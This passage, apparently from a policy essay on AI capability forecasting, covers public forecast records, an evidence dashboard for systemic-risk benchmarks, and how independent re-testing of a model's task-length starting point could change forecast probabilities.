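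The public part of a forecast record could work like the dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026). The dashboard collects benchmark evidence relevant to the Code and shows where each benchmark comes from, how the totals change when scores are combined differently, which results are missing and which risks the tests cover poorly. Its developers intend it for inspecting evidence and do not certify any provider as compliant. With a similar forecast record, a reader could replace the 131-day doubling time with 89 days, see how far the forecast date moves, and ask why the company gave the faster rate only a 25% weight.

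Someone who repeats a forecast's arithmetic can discover that the method was selective, but not that an input was false. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, since outsiders can't tell from a document whether a company does what it describes. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised to share its evaluation results.

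The eight-hour starting point is the input most worth checking for the 64-hour tier. An outside evaluator could repeat that test on the January model with a different harness. If the evaluator measured 16 hours, the unadjusted chance for the October model would rise from 31% to 69%, assuming the range also doubled. This would take a few weeks of access to one model, and the company could arrange it before the security upgrade is half finished.
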